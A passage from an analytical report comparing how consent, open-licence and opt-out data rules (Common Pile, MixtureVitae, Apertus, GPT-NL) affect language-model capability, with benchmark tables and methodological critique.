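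The case is much weaker for a project that cares about consent. Such a project would reject a textbook whose author never agreed to training but accept questions written by a model trained on it, so the author's work would still help train the new model indirectly. By that standard, the Common Pile's rule is the consistent one. The Common Pile paper presents this rule as a cautious response to an unsettled question, not as a finding that text from such models is unlawful.

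Even the cautious rule has to specify how much model involvement is acceptable. Kandpal and colleagues transcribed their YouTube videos with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, so a model produced that text too, although the words are the speaker's. A model does a little more in Common Corpus, where Langlais and colleagues use one built on Meta's Llama 3 to correct scanning errors. They acknowledge that it can act as a rewriting tool on badly damaged pages. Using a model to write new exam questions goes further still. If a corpus labelled each document with the model involved and what it did, users could decide for themselves which documents to accept. The labels would also help because models can pass on their traits through text they generate.

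One fix would be to generate the synthetic text with a model trained only on openly licensed data, but a model that solves 6 per cent of primary-school word problems can't write reliable solutions to them.

The dispute also matters for capability, because much of MixtureVitae's advantage over Comma comes from material that the Common Pile's rule excludes. A developer who adopts that rule should expect results closer to Comma's.

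### Why the cost estimates disagree

Kandpal and colleagues concluded that their 7-billion-parameter Comma models perform comparably to Llama 1 and Llama 2. In the shared-recipe study, the same data ranks near the bottom of the table, but the two results can both be right.

| Comparison | Same recipe | Points lost by licensed data |
|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T and Llama 1, all tests | No | −1.3 (Comma ahead) |
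| Comma 1T and Llama 1, without code | No | 1.0 |
| Comma and FineWeb, 28 billion tokens | Yes | 3.2 |
| Comma and the Pile, 300 billion tokens | Yes | 4 |
| Comma and FineWeb-Edu, 300 billion tokens | Yes | 7 |
| Comma and Nemotron-CC-HQ, 300 billion tokens | Yes | 14 |
| MixtureVitae and FineWeb-Edu, 300 billion tokens | Yes | 1 |

Comma is compared with models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become much better at filtering web data. Matching Llama 1 means matching older datasets such as the Pile, from 2020, which scores 54 under the shared recipe, and SlimPajama, a cleaned-up version of an open imitation of Llama 1's training data, which scores 55. The better web corpora score between 57 and 64.

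The recipe also has a large effect on scores. Nezhurina and colleagues compared their FineWeb-Edu model with one of the same size that Hugging Face had trained on the same dataset. Their model scored 56.7 and Hugging Face's scored 54.1, although Hugging Face had used 50 billion more tokens. On C4, the difference was 4.2 points. A better recipe can therefore make up for more than half of the seven-point gap between Comma and FineWeb-Edu, and Comma's recipe was newer than Llama's.

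Finally, different tests favour different datasets. Comma's lead over Llama 1 depends on two coding tests, and the 11-test average includes no coding tests.

Comparisons with published models can easily mislead. EuroLLM, a multilingual European model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens and scores 52 on the 11 tests. The model trained on Comma data for 300 billion tokens scores 50. It would be true to say that openly licensed data came within two points of EuroLLM with a thirteenth of the tokens, but that would leave out that the same data was seven points behind FineWeb-Edu.

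The shared-recipe figures are the better guide to how much a licence rule lowers capability, provided that both sides have the same access to synthetic text. Comma contains no text written by a language model, and it trails FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which consist largely of filtered web text, by seven and nine points respectively. MixtureVitae uses synthetic text and trails Nemotron-CC-HQ, which also uses it, by eight. The loss at this size is therefore probably about seven to nine points on these tests, which is larger than the Comma paper suggests and larger than MixtureVitae's one-point gap to FineWeb-Edu.

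### Filtering by licence at the fine-tuning stage

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, October 2026) measured how licence filtering affects capability at a later stage of training. Li fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 4B to read reports of medical trials. Given an article, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, the model must classify the outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or not different. Li registered the analysis plan before testing the licence-filtered model, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

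The articles come from an open-access archive, but many have non-commercial or no-derivatives licences or the publisher's own terms. A rule that admitted only CC BY, CC0 and public-domain articles kept 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles. Training on the smaller set with the same set-up lowered accuracy from 94 per cent by 1.23 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.34 to 2.07), or about 15 of the 1,218 questions.

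The loss is small and probably real, but it has two possible causes that the experiment can't tell apart:

```
accuracy(all 2,657) − accuracy(licensed 1,431)
  =  accuracy(all 2,657) − accuracy(random 1,431)        fewer articles
  +  accuracy(random 1,431) − accuracy(licensed 1,431)   different articles
```

Li did not train the middle model, the one on a random 1,431 articles, so the loss could come from having fewer articles or from having a different mix of them. With 46 per cent of the articles gone, some loss would be likely even if the licences had been assigned at random. Journals that publish under CC BY may also cover different kinds of trial, and nearly half of the test articles come from outside the permitted group. Collecting more CC BY articles would fix a loss caused by size, but might not fix one caused by the mix.

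A developer loses the whole 0.0123 either way. But that figure reflects only filtering the fine-tuning data. Alibaba has not published Qwen3's pretraining text, which may include the articles that Li excluded, so the base model could already have learned from them. A model whose pretraining data was also licensed might lose more.

### What no test covers

The largest model in the shared-recipe study has 1.7 billion parameters. The Comma models have 7 billion, but they have no counterpart trained on unrestricted data with the same recipe. There is no comparable evidence on how much capability a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would lose under a licence rule. Larger models need more text, and openly licensed text runs out sooner than unrestricted text, so the capability gap could widen with scale. It could also narrow if larger models learn more from each repeated page.

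Each dataset and size had one training run, with no repeats, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. In the Comma project's own repeated runs, minor changes to the recipe moved the harder ARC score by more than five points. This is a reason to trust gaps that appear across many tests more than any single row of the table above.

None of the pretraining comparisons includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training could shrink the gap, since instruction examples teach models to answer lettered multiple-choice questions, the skill on which MixtureVitae gained most. It is less likely to supply the everyday knowledge that Comma lacks. Developers would also face the synthetic-text question again during post-training.

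None of the 11 tests covers agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out a task over many steps. They also leave out long documents, open-ended writing and factual reliability, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. Comma's relative strength in code might help an agent that writes software, but a score on short Python exercises is weak evidence of that.

Some of the missing evidence would take fairly little compute to get. The team extended only Nemotron-CC-HQ, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu to a trillion tokens, and left the three licensed datasets at 300 billion. A trillion-token run on MixtureVitae would have to repeat its text nearly five times, which would properly test the effect of licensed data's scarcity. By the team's figures, each such run at 1.7 billion parameters takes about 19,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about three days on 252 of them.

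## Apertus: obeying web opt-outs, including late ones

Apertus, the Swiss family of open models, has a looser rule than GPT-NL or the openly licensed corpora. Its developers use a web page unless the site has objected, which leaves them most of the web. If a site objects after crawlers have copied its pages, the developers remove those pages too.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Each was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 32 times as many as the Comma dataset contains. About 40 per cent of the training data is in languages other than English, according to Ibrahim's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), an article for the news site Swissinfo.

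### Applying 2025 objections to older crawls

Common Crawl's crawler checks a site's robots.txt when it visits. If a health site allowed crawlers in 2016 and blocked them in 2023, Common Crawl would stop collecting its pages, but the 2016 copies would stay in the archive and could end up in any dataset built from it, including FineWeb.

To catch late opt-outs, the Apertus team applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to crawls of any age. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter and measures how much capability models lose when it is used. The paper's three supervisors also lead Apertus, so they had a stake in finding a small loss.

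The filter drops a site if its robots.txt blocks all crawlers or any of 11 named ones, among them OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that some newspapers, including The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, have licensing deals with OpenAI and allow its crawlers but block its competitors'. The filter removes these newspapers, which is reasonable because a deal with OpenAI doesn't give a Swiss university permission. It also removes a site that blocked only ByteDance's crawler, even if its owner only wanted to reduce server load and never thought about training.

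The filter can even remove openly licensed text. Stack Exchange, one of Comma's main sources, is among the 50 domains that lost the most documents. So is BioMed Central, a publisher of open-access medical journals.

A site that first blocked crawlers in March 2025 did so too late for the filter to exclude it, although the first models came out six months later. The developers can leave the site out of later training data, but Apertus 1.5 continues training from the first version's parameters, so it may retain what that version learned from the site. In the model card *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI promises to respect opt-outs retroactively "where possible". It also says it handles requests to delete personal data by updating its filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. New weights do not guarantee that the model has forgotten the data unless the team retrains it from scratch.

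### Limiting word-for-word recall

Apertus also trains with the Goldfish objective, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024 to stop models from memorising passages. In ordinary pretraining, the model pays a penalty at every token according to how little probability it gave to the token that came next. The Goldfish objective skips the penalty at some tokens:

```
ordinary loss  = average of −log p(token | text before it), over all tokens
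Goldfish loss  = the same average, leaving out the skipped tokens
skip a token if hash(the h tokens before it) is divisible by k
```

A hash turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. On average, the rule skips one token in k. The skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

Suppose k is 50 and a news article has 500 tokens. The rule skips about ten of them, and the model has to guess each one from its general knowledge of the language. If it guesses right 60 per cent of the time, it will reproduce the whole article in about 0.6 per cent of attempts.

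Popular articles appear on many pages, so if the rule skipped tokens at random, a model that saw an article 30 times would probably learn every word. With the hash, exact copies on different websites have the same gaps. But if a copy changes a word shortly before a gap, the gap moves, and the model can learn the missing token from that copy.

The objective makes copying less likely, but the model still learns facts and style from the article. The objective helps publishers who worry about verbatim output but does little for those who object to training itself.

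### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues measured the data compliance gap by comparing models that differ only in whether their training corpus excludes sites that have opted out. Filtering their corpus, FineWeb-Edu, removed 8 per cent of its tokens. The mix of text changed little, with somewhat less news and science and somewhat more personal blogging.

They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One used the full corpus and one the filtered corpus. A third used the filtered corpus with 1,158 news publishers also removed, to simulate the whole news industry opting out.

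| Test (% correct) | Full corpus | Opt-outs removed | Opt-outs and news removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder set) | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 | 25 |
| ARC (easier set) | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 25 |
| CommonSenseQA | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 25 |
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 25 |
| PIQA | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 50 |
| Social IQA | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 33 |
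| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 25 |
| LAMBADA | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | near 0 |
| Winogrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 50 |
| Average of all ten | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.8 | |
| Average without Winogrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 | |

On the full average, the model that obeyed opt-outs did slightly better than the one that ignored them. Winogrande alone produces that lead. Without it, the model trained on the full corpus is ahead by 0.3 points, and it scores higher on five of the nine remaining tests, ties on two and trails on two. (The paper prints 42.6 for the model without news, but its ten scores average 42.75.)

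Neither gap is good evidence of a real difference, because the table shows only one model per corpus, and the Comma project's repeated runs showed how far a single score can move by chance. The models were also barely better than guessing on CommonSenseQA and OpenBookQA. The experiment shows that obeying the opt-outs of January 2025 did not cause a large loss of general knowledge in a small model, but it could not have detected a loss of half a point.

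Like the Comma team's small test, this one couldn't show any effect of data scarcity, because each run used only about 2 per cent of the filtered corpus's 4.5 trillion tokens.

Fan and colleagues did find a gap on Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by type. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false statements written to fool a model. They suggest that scientific and medical sites supply much of the structured text, and that newspapers help models resist false claims.

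### Where medical text made a difference

A second experiment tested what would happen if a developer obtained the missing text later, for instance through a licence. Fan and colleagues took a model pretrained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered data and trained it on another 100 billion with a falling learning rate. In some runs they put back text from the most affected news, medical, or maths and science sites. They also ran a shorter version, with 90 billion tokens followed by 10 billion.

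| Test (% correct) | Total tokens | Filtered data only | Medical text restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 100 billion | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Pinocchio (health and science) | 100 billion | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Pinocchio (health and science) | 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 46.9 |

Restoring medical text raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points in the longer run but didn't help in the shorter one. Restoring news or maths and science text in the longer run changed the score by only 0.2 points either way. The medical gain is larger, but it amounts to eight questions on the standard 500-question PubMedQA test set. The gain on the health and science questions in Pinocchio makes a real effect more likely.

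The medical sites, which include WebMD, Healthline and BioMed Central, had about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the news sites. That may be why only the medical text had a clear effect. Even so, the team mixed it in at its natural rate, so only about 200 million of the final 100 billion tokens would have been medical. A developer who wanted a medical model could add far more medical text.

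Developers may be able to close some of this gap without paying licence fees. BioMed Central publishes most of its articles under CC BY, so a developer could collect them through a channel the publisher permits. The robots.txt filter discards them along with WebMD's pages because it does not check licences.

### News and what the models remembered

Removing the 1,158 news publishers cut the filtered corpus by another 4 per cent and left the scores almost unchanged. Fan and colleagues conclude that newspaper articles may matter less than people expect. That holds for these tests, but few of them depend on news. Even the Pinocchio questions about facts that change over time come from edits to Wikipedia, which remained in the corpus. Reuters-QA is a better test because it uses Reuters articles published from 2021 onward. Restoring ten news sites lowered the score on it from 65.1 to 64.6, but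 the ten did not include Reuters.

To measure memorisation, the team gave each model the first 256 tokens of 12,800 sampled New York Times articles and found the longest passage that its continuation shared with the original. These passages averaged 21.27 for the model trained on the filtered corpus, 8 per cent shorter than the 23.11 for the model trained on the full corpus. The filtered model also did slightly worse on questions about the articles' content, with 27.5 per cent correct against 28.9 per cent, though guessing would give 25 per cent.

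Both falls are small because a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorises few articles even without filtering. In the same test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 averaged 24.35 at 1.5 billion parameters and 30.99 at 7 billion. Filtering might therefore make more difference in a model the size of Apertus 70B, and Fan and colleagues say their results may not carry over to larger models.

### Republished copies

The filtered model could still recall some New York Times text because other websites had copied it. Fan and colleagues counted the documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with pages from three sites that had opted out.

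| Site | Matching documents, full corpus | Matching documents, filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Three quarters of the New York Times matches remained after filtering. In one case, a blog had republished an article about a quantum computing laboratory. The blog doesn't block crawlers, so the article stays in the corpus even though its original publisher objected. Such copies weaken the protection of an opt-out. They also reduce the measured loss in capability from obeying opt-outs, because facts the newspaper withheld are often available in a copy.

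Not every match is an unauthorised copy. Many matches on Stack Exchange are quotations from elsewhere, such as a verse of Poe's "The Raven". Medical Xpress, a health news site, often republishes university press releases. The filter removes its version and leaves the university's own page, which is probably what the university would want.

A developer could close the gap by removing every page that shares a long passage with a site that has opted out. That would also delete book reviews, legitimate quotations and the press releases, and the developer would have to keep a copy or fingerprint of the forbidden text to find the matches. Fan and colleagues used the matches only to measure the problem, and they regard following each page's robots.txt as the most practical rule available.

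### How fast websites have closed

The more sites opt out, the more training data a developer loses by obeying opt-outs. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked opt-outs across about 14,000 web domains whose text appears in three widely used corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used archived robots.txt files from 2016 onward to count the tokens from sites that fully block at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive.

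That share rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. Among the roughly 4,000 largest domains, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year. Among the news sites in that group, it rose from 3 to nearly 45 per cent. The increase began soon after OpenAI published the name of its crawler in August 2023. Sites holding 25.9 per cent of the tokens from C4's largest domains blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the highest figure for any company. Sites holding only 4.1 per cent blocked Meta's, probably because many site owners don't know every company's crawlers by name.

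Longpre and colleagues forecast that a further 2 to 4 per cent of tokens would be off limits by April 2025. The 8 per cent that the Apertus filter removed in January 2025 fits that forecast, though it is based on a different corpus and a different list of crawlers.

Two later studies counted websites instead of tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited sites in August and September 2025, and Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 for *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026).

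| What was counted | Date | Share that opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in three web corpora | April 2024 | 5–7% |
| Tokens from the largest domains | April 2024 | 20–33% |
| Top million sites, blocking GPTBot | 2025 | 10.6% |
| Top thousand sites, blocking GPTBot | 2025 | 25.2% |
| News outlets, blocking GPTBot | 2025 | 34.2% |
| Sites in Germany, any AI opt-out | October 2026 | 0.7% |
| Sites in the Czech Republic, any AI opt-out | October 2026 | 3.8% |

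These rows count different things, so they don't form a trend. Popular sites opt out far more than ordinary ones, and Lawenda's lists consist mostly of ordinary sites. The lists also undercount opt-outs, because they come from Common Crawl and leave out sites that block its crawler. Lawenda tested this with a random sample from the Slovak domain registry and found that the Common Crawl list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

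Repeating the Apertus experiment now would probably remove more text. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu pages from popular domains, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. A rule that applied those blocks retroactively would remove all of that text. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 8 per cent, because popular sites are more likely to block crawlers.

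Among news outlets that a media-rating site judged highly factual, 55.4 per cent block GPTBot, compared with 3.7 per cent of those it rated low. Obeying opt-outs could therefore also make the news a model trains on less reliable overall, and none of the ten general tests would reveal this. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no fall in educational quality. The share of FineWeb that passed the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards.

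### What a robots.txt file leaves out

Applying opt-outs retroactively requires guessing what the owner meant, because robots.txt can't specify which dates a block covers. A newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2023 might object to any use of its archive, or might only want to protect this week's articles. The Apertus filter treats the objection as covering everything, which is safer if the aim is to respect owners.

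The format lets owners name crawlers but not uses, so Longpre and colleagues suggest letting them state which uses they permit, such as search engines only, or only AI that credits its sources. Cloudflare's Content Signals does part of this by letting owners set separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. In Lawenda's data it accounts for 81 per cent of Czech opt-outs and 75 per cent of Slovak ones. Cloudflare introduced it after January 2025, and a filter that looks only for blocked crawlers would miss a site that opted out only through Content Signals.

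Sites also make mistakes when naming crawlers. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5 per cent of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic told them it did not own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Of these names, the Apertus list includes only ClaudeBot, so the filter would keep such a site unless the site blocked another crawler on the list.

Terms of service can express more than robots.txt, but software can't easily act on them. By 2024 they restricted crawling or AI use for about 45 per cent of C4's tokens, compared with about 5 per cent for robots.txt. Many of these terms were general bans on automated copying, written without AI in mind. Lawenda searched the terms pages of ordinary sites for opt-outs that mention data mining or AI training, and found them on fewer than one site in a thousand.

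An opt-out also doesn't necessarily record the owner's decision, because website platforms and hosting companies often write robots.txt for their customers. Lawenda attributes 78 per cent of Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of Slovak ones to such defaults, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in Poland, Hungary and Germany. On platforms that block training by default, 60 to 95 per cent of sites opt out, but at most 2.1 per cent do where owners have to switch the setting on. Lawenda calls this delegated consent. It makes an opt-out weaker evidence of objection, since many owners never chose it, and the lack of one weaker evidence of consent, since many owners would probably have kept a block if their platform had set one.

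### Apertus against other models

Ibrahim reports that, at its release, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus scored well below open-weight models of similar size on the team's own benchmarks, especially in programming, maths and reasoning. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data secret.) Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that it launched about two years behind the best American models.

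Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). It adds 2 trillion tokens of training to the larger model and 4 trillion to the smaller, along with image and audio input, a reasoning mode and better post-training. Swiss AI says Apertus 1.5 performs comparably to other models of similar size, but released it before publishing detailed benchmark results.

Outside users are more reserved. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages, but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. The Zurich agency Liip tried it in a chatbot that answers questions about the city, alongside GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that OpenAI family. Ibrahim reports that Liip found Apertus 1.5 more useful than its predecessor and more likely to indicate when it lacked information. It still trailed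 commercial models on faithfulness, meaning whether the sources support every part of an answer. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models.

This gap reflects more than the effect of obeying opt-outs. Apertus 1.0 trained on fewer than half as many tokens as Qwen3 8B, and its training data covers more than 1,800 languages, which leaves less room for the English text, maths and code that most benchmarks test. Its developers also had only a share of a public supercomputer and less post-training experience than the large companies. Liip traced one wrong answer about Zurich's population partly to the search software around the model, which had picked an outdated source.

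The improvement from Apertus 1.0 to 1.5 is further evidence that respecting opt-outs did not cause the whole gap, because the team kept that policy and still narrowed the gap.

Data restrictions probably explain part of what remains. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Apertus, says that a fully open project has to forgo some data and loses capability as a result. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy thinks the loss is slight. Both are describing a wider limit than robots.txt. Apertus relies on data that outsiders can inspect, while commercial developers can also use private and licensed datasets, which Apertus would still lack if it ignored opt-outs but used only public data.

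To measure how much honoring opt-outs reduces Apertus's capability, the team would have to train a matching model on the unfiltered crawl. Even the 8-billion-parameter version would need another 15 trillion tokens of training, and Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public AI computing. Until someone trains such a model, the best evidence comes from models about a fiftieth the size of Apertus 70B.

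## GPT-NL: training only on data with permission

GPT-NL, a Dutch public project, uses a text only if its owner has allowed it through a licence or a signed agreement, whereas Apertus uses a web page unless its owner has objected. TNO, the Netherlands' organisation for applied research, runs the project with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI). They started in 2023, and TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) puts the starting budget at 13.5 million euros and the team at about 25 people.

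The model has 26 billion parameters and follows the design of Google's Gemma 3. According to *System Architecture Document Training Pipeline* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), the team trained it between June and December 2025 on 88 Nvidia H100 chips of the national supercomputer. They used almost 2 trillion tokens, as many as for the larger Comma model and about an eighth as many as for Apertus.

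### What the rules let in

The project leaves out the general web crawl and all share-alike text, including Wikipedia. It accepts code only under the four common licences whose terms van Oort and colleagues thought easiest to apply to training. The team got explicit consent from the owners of some websites before crawling them.

Leaving out Wikipedia is the most disputed of these choices. In Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller calls the Dutch Wikipedia easily the most comprehensive body of high-quality Dutch text and finds its exclusion hard to understand. He thinks the team is almost certainly wrong to fear that the share-alike clause in Wikipedia's license could apply to the model.

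The team recovered some of the facts from Wikidata, a CC0-licensed database that Wikipedia's volunteers also maintain. A script turned each entry into a Dutch sentence, such as one stating that Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange. Phi-4, an openly licensed Microsoft model, then rephrased the sentences, though van Oort and colleagues say the results still read worse than human writing.

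The table groups the Dutch text by origin. The last row is the project's unpublished licensed text.

| Source | Dutch tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 |
| Other government, parliamentary, court and EU documents | 10.5 |
| YouTube transcripts, machine-translated into Dutch | 6.2 |
| Libraries and archives, at least 100 years old | 4.1 |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 1.3 |
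| Teaching materials, research and other small collections | 0.2 |
| Openly licensed web pages | 0.04 |
| News publishers and other partners, under agreement | about 25 |

About two thirds of the public Dutch text is official paperwork. About three quarters of the 207 billion tokens of English text are out-of-copyright books, newspapers and similar material. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the public corpus has little recent information about the world, and the news archives were meant to supply it.

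The YouTube row doesn't fit with the rest. The transcripts come from YouTube Commons, which the Common Pile's makers rejected. GPT-NL's rule was to admit no web page with a wrongly identified licence, but it took a sixth of its public Dutch text from this collection, which has a known problem with licence laundering. The transcripts are also of poor quality. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues print one sample that is a garbled Dutch version of a video about cryptocurrency prices.

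Dutch made up 11 per cent of the available tokens, and the team repeated it to bring its share of training to 23 per cent. On average, they trained the model on the Dutch text about seven times. Much of the licensed text arrived after training had begun, so they first used it in the second of three main passes over the data.

### Reading a licence from the page's structure

Only 0.04 billion of these tokens come from the open web. However, the project worked with the Dutch Language Institute and the university KU Leuven to build a better tool for finding licensed pages there, the Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus (C5).

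Earlier corpora mostly searched a page's code for a link to the Creative Commons website. That search can't distinguish a site-wide licence from an article about Creative Commons. C5 instead parses the page into its parts, as a browser does, and looks for licences in the places where site owners declare them:

1. It collects every candidate, including tags in the page's hidden header, blocks of machine-readable data, and ordinary links.
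2. It records where each one stood, such as the header, the body or the footer.
3. It notes whether the candidates name different licences.
4. It ranks them by reliability, so that a licence tag in the hidden header outranks a link somewhere in the text.

A developer can then choose how much evidence to require. One who wants a large corpus might accept any link, while a cautious one might accept only a site-wide declaration with no conflicts.

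A licence's position on a page suggests what it covers but doesn't prove it. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a footer saying that the site's icons are under CC BY. The notice is in the right place and names the right licence, but it doesn't cover the text. Software that parses only the structure would accept the page, so the team added a manual check.

### From 2.76 billion tokens to 37 million words

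In seven Common Crawl snapshots, C5 found 2.8 million Dutch pages with some Creative Commons licence, totalling 2.76 billion tokens. GPT-NL kept 37 million words, roughly 1.5 per cent.

The team grouped the pages by website and dropped every site whose licence was not CC BY, CC0 or a public-domain mark. It then kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer. Finally, it checked by hand the remaining sites with more than 250,000 words and kept only those that passed. The text from these sites went through the same cleaning as the rest of the corpus, which removes low-quality text, harmful language and duplicates.

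Many of the rejected pages must have had a correctly detected licence that the project doesn't accept, such as Wikipedia's, so the 98.5 per cent loss isn't the detector's error rate. Others were repeats, because C5 keeps every copy and the same page can appear in several snapshots. But even if every page had appeared in all seven, leaving about 394 million tokens of distinct text, GPT-NL would have kept only a tenth of it, so repeat crawling alone can't account for the loss. Van Oort and colleagues don't publish the number of tokens left after each step, so readers can't tell how much of the rest was due to licences, quality or the manual check.

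The size threshold in the last step probably removed a good deal of usable text. For example, it would exclude a gardener's website with 80,000 words under CC BY, because sites that small were not checked. The Common Pile's web filter had a similar bias towards large sites. More staff could reduce the loss without relaxing any licence rule, and the project has published the full C5 data so that others can try.

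### Scores close to guessing

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues tested the pretrained model on EuroEval, a collection of benchmarks for European languages. For grammar, knowledge and common sense, the score is a correlation between the model's answers and the right ones, in which 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. If there are four options and the answers are spread evenly, it works out as:

```
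score = 100 × (share correct − 0.25) / 0.75
```

A model that gets 40 per cent of such questions right would score 20. The other tests use different scales, and the Dutch and English versions often contain different questions, so each score is best compared with other models' scores on the same test.

| Task | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive or negative | 90 | 58 |
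| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 36 | 38 |
| Recognising ungrammatical sentences | 19 | 17 |
| Answering questions about a given passage | 51 | 66 |
| Knowledge (Dutch MMLU, and a test about life in the UK) | 2 | 10 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | −2 | 3 |
| Summarising | 61 | 67 |

A score of 2 on Dutch MMLU would mean answering about 26.5 per cent of the questions correctly. HellaSwag was also the weak point for models trained on the openly licensed English corpora, but none of them scored this close to guessing.

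The test format may be part of the problem. EuroEval asks the model to reply with the letter of the right option, and de Oliveira Filho and colleagues blame this for the low grammar score. In their checks during training, the model scored about 80 per cent on the English PIQA test and 60 per cent on the easier ARC set. The PIQA score compares well with the larger Comma model's 72.5 per cent, although the two teams may have set up the test differently. But the model also stayed near chance on the team's in-training version of Dutch HellaSwag, which has it select the most plausible continuation. The Dutch questions are machine translations, which could make them harder, though other models are tested on the same translations.

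TNO released these figures in a technical document without drawing much attention to them. In June 2026 Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the NFI's part of the project until September 2025, analysed them in a blog post, which Keller summarises. Rijgersberg compared GPT-NL with the project's two reference models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 7B, and with Mistral Small 3.2, a more recent European model. He used four Dutch tests, covering knowledge, grammar, reading comprehension and summarising. At least two of the three models beat GPT-NL on each test, although none was trained specifically for Dutch.

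Rijgersberg repeatedly attributes the weakness to the project's data rules. He says the project had under 55 billion tokens of Dutch text, while the training document lists 61 billion. For comparison, he cites HPLT 3.0, a European web corpus that the rules excluded, which has more than 150 billion Dutch tokens.

### Keller's case against abstention

To find out how much of the problem came from respecting copyright, Keller compared GPT-NL with Apertus, which also takes copyright seriously but relies on the EU's mining exception. Apertus-8B scored 41.46 on Dutch MMLU, or about 56 per cent of answers right by the formula above. It also beat GPT-NL on the other three tests, with less than a third as many parameters.

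He concludes from this that GPT-NL's problem is its refusal to use text that the law allows. He argues that its rules go beyond copyright law and are closer to the law that many rightholders would like. The rules reduce the volume and variety of the training data, since council minutes and newspaper archives can't match the range of subjects and styles on the web.

Keller concedes that this is not a controlled experiment, because Apertus has a larger and differently composed corpus and the models differ in other ways. He still considers the direction of the difference "hard to argue with". That is a fair judgement of which project made the more capable model for its size. It doesn't show how much the permission rule reduced capability, because Apertus trained on more than seven times as many tokens, and much of that difference reflects a supercomputer budget.

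The Comma models help test his conclusion, because their makers also used no unlicensed text. The larger one trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-NL, with about a quarter of the parameters, and got 49.8 per cent on English MMLU, equivalent to 33 on EuroEval's scale. The comparison is rough because the languages and test formats differ, but it suggests that a model trained without unlicensed text need not score near chance on knowledge. Comma's training data included Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, which GPT-NL excluded because of their share-alike terms. GPT-NL's stricter rule on share-alike text may therefore have hurt its performance as much as the decision not to crawl the web.

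A small experiment could test this. The project's code already includes a configuration for a one-billion-parameter model. The team could train that model three times on the same number of tokens, first using the project's corpus, then adding Dutch Wikipedia, and then adding the web text as well.

Training GPT-NL only on data with permission also has a legal benefit that benchmarks don't measure. Keller assumes that the text and data mining exception covers AI training. The EU court's Advocate General agrees in principle, but the judges have not ruled. If they decided that the exception doesn't cover training, Apertus would have a much larger problem than GPT-NL.

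### What the model is for

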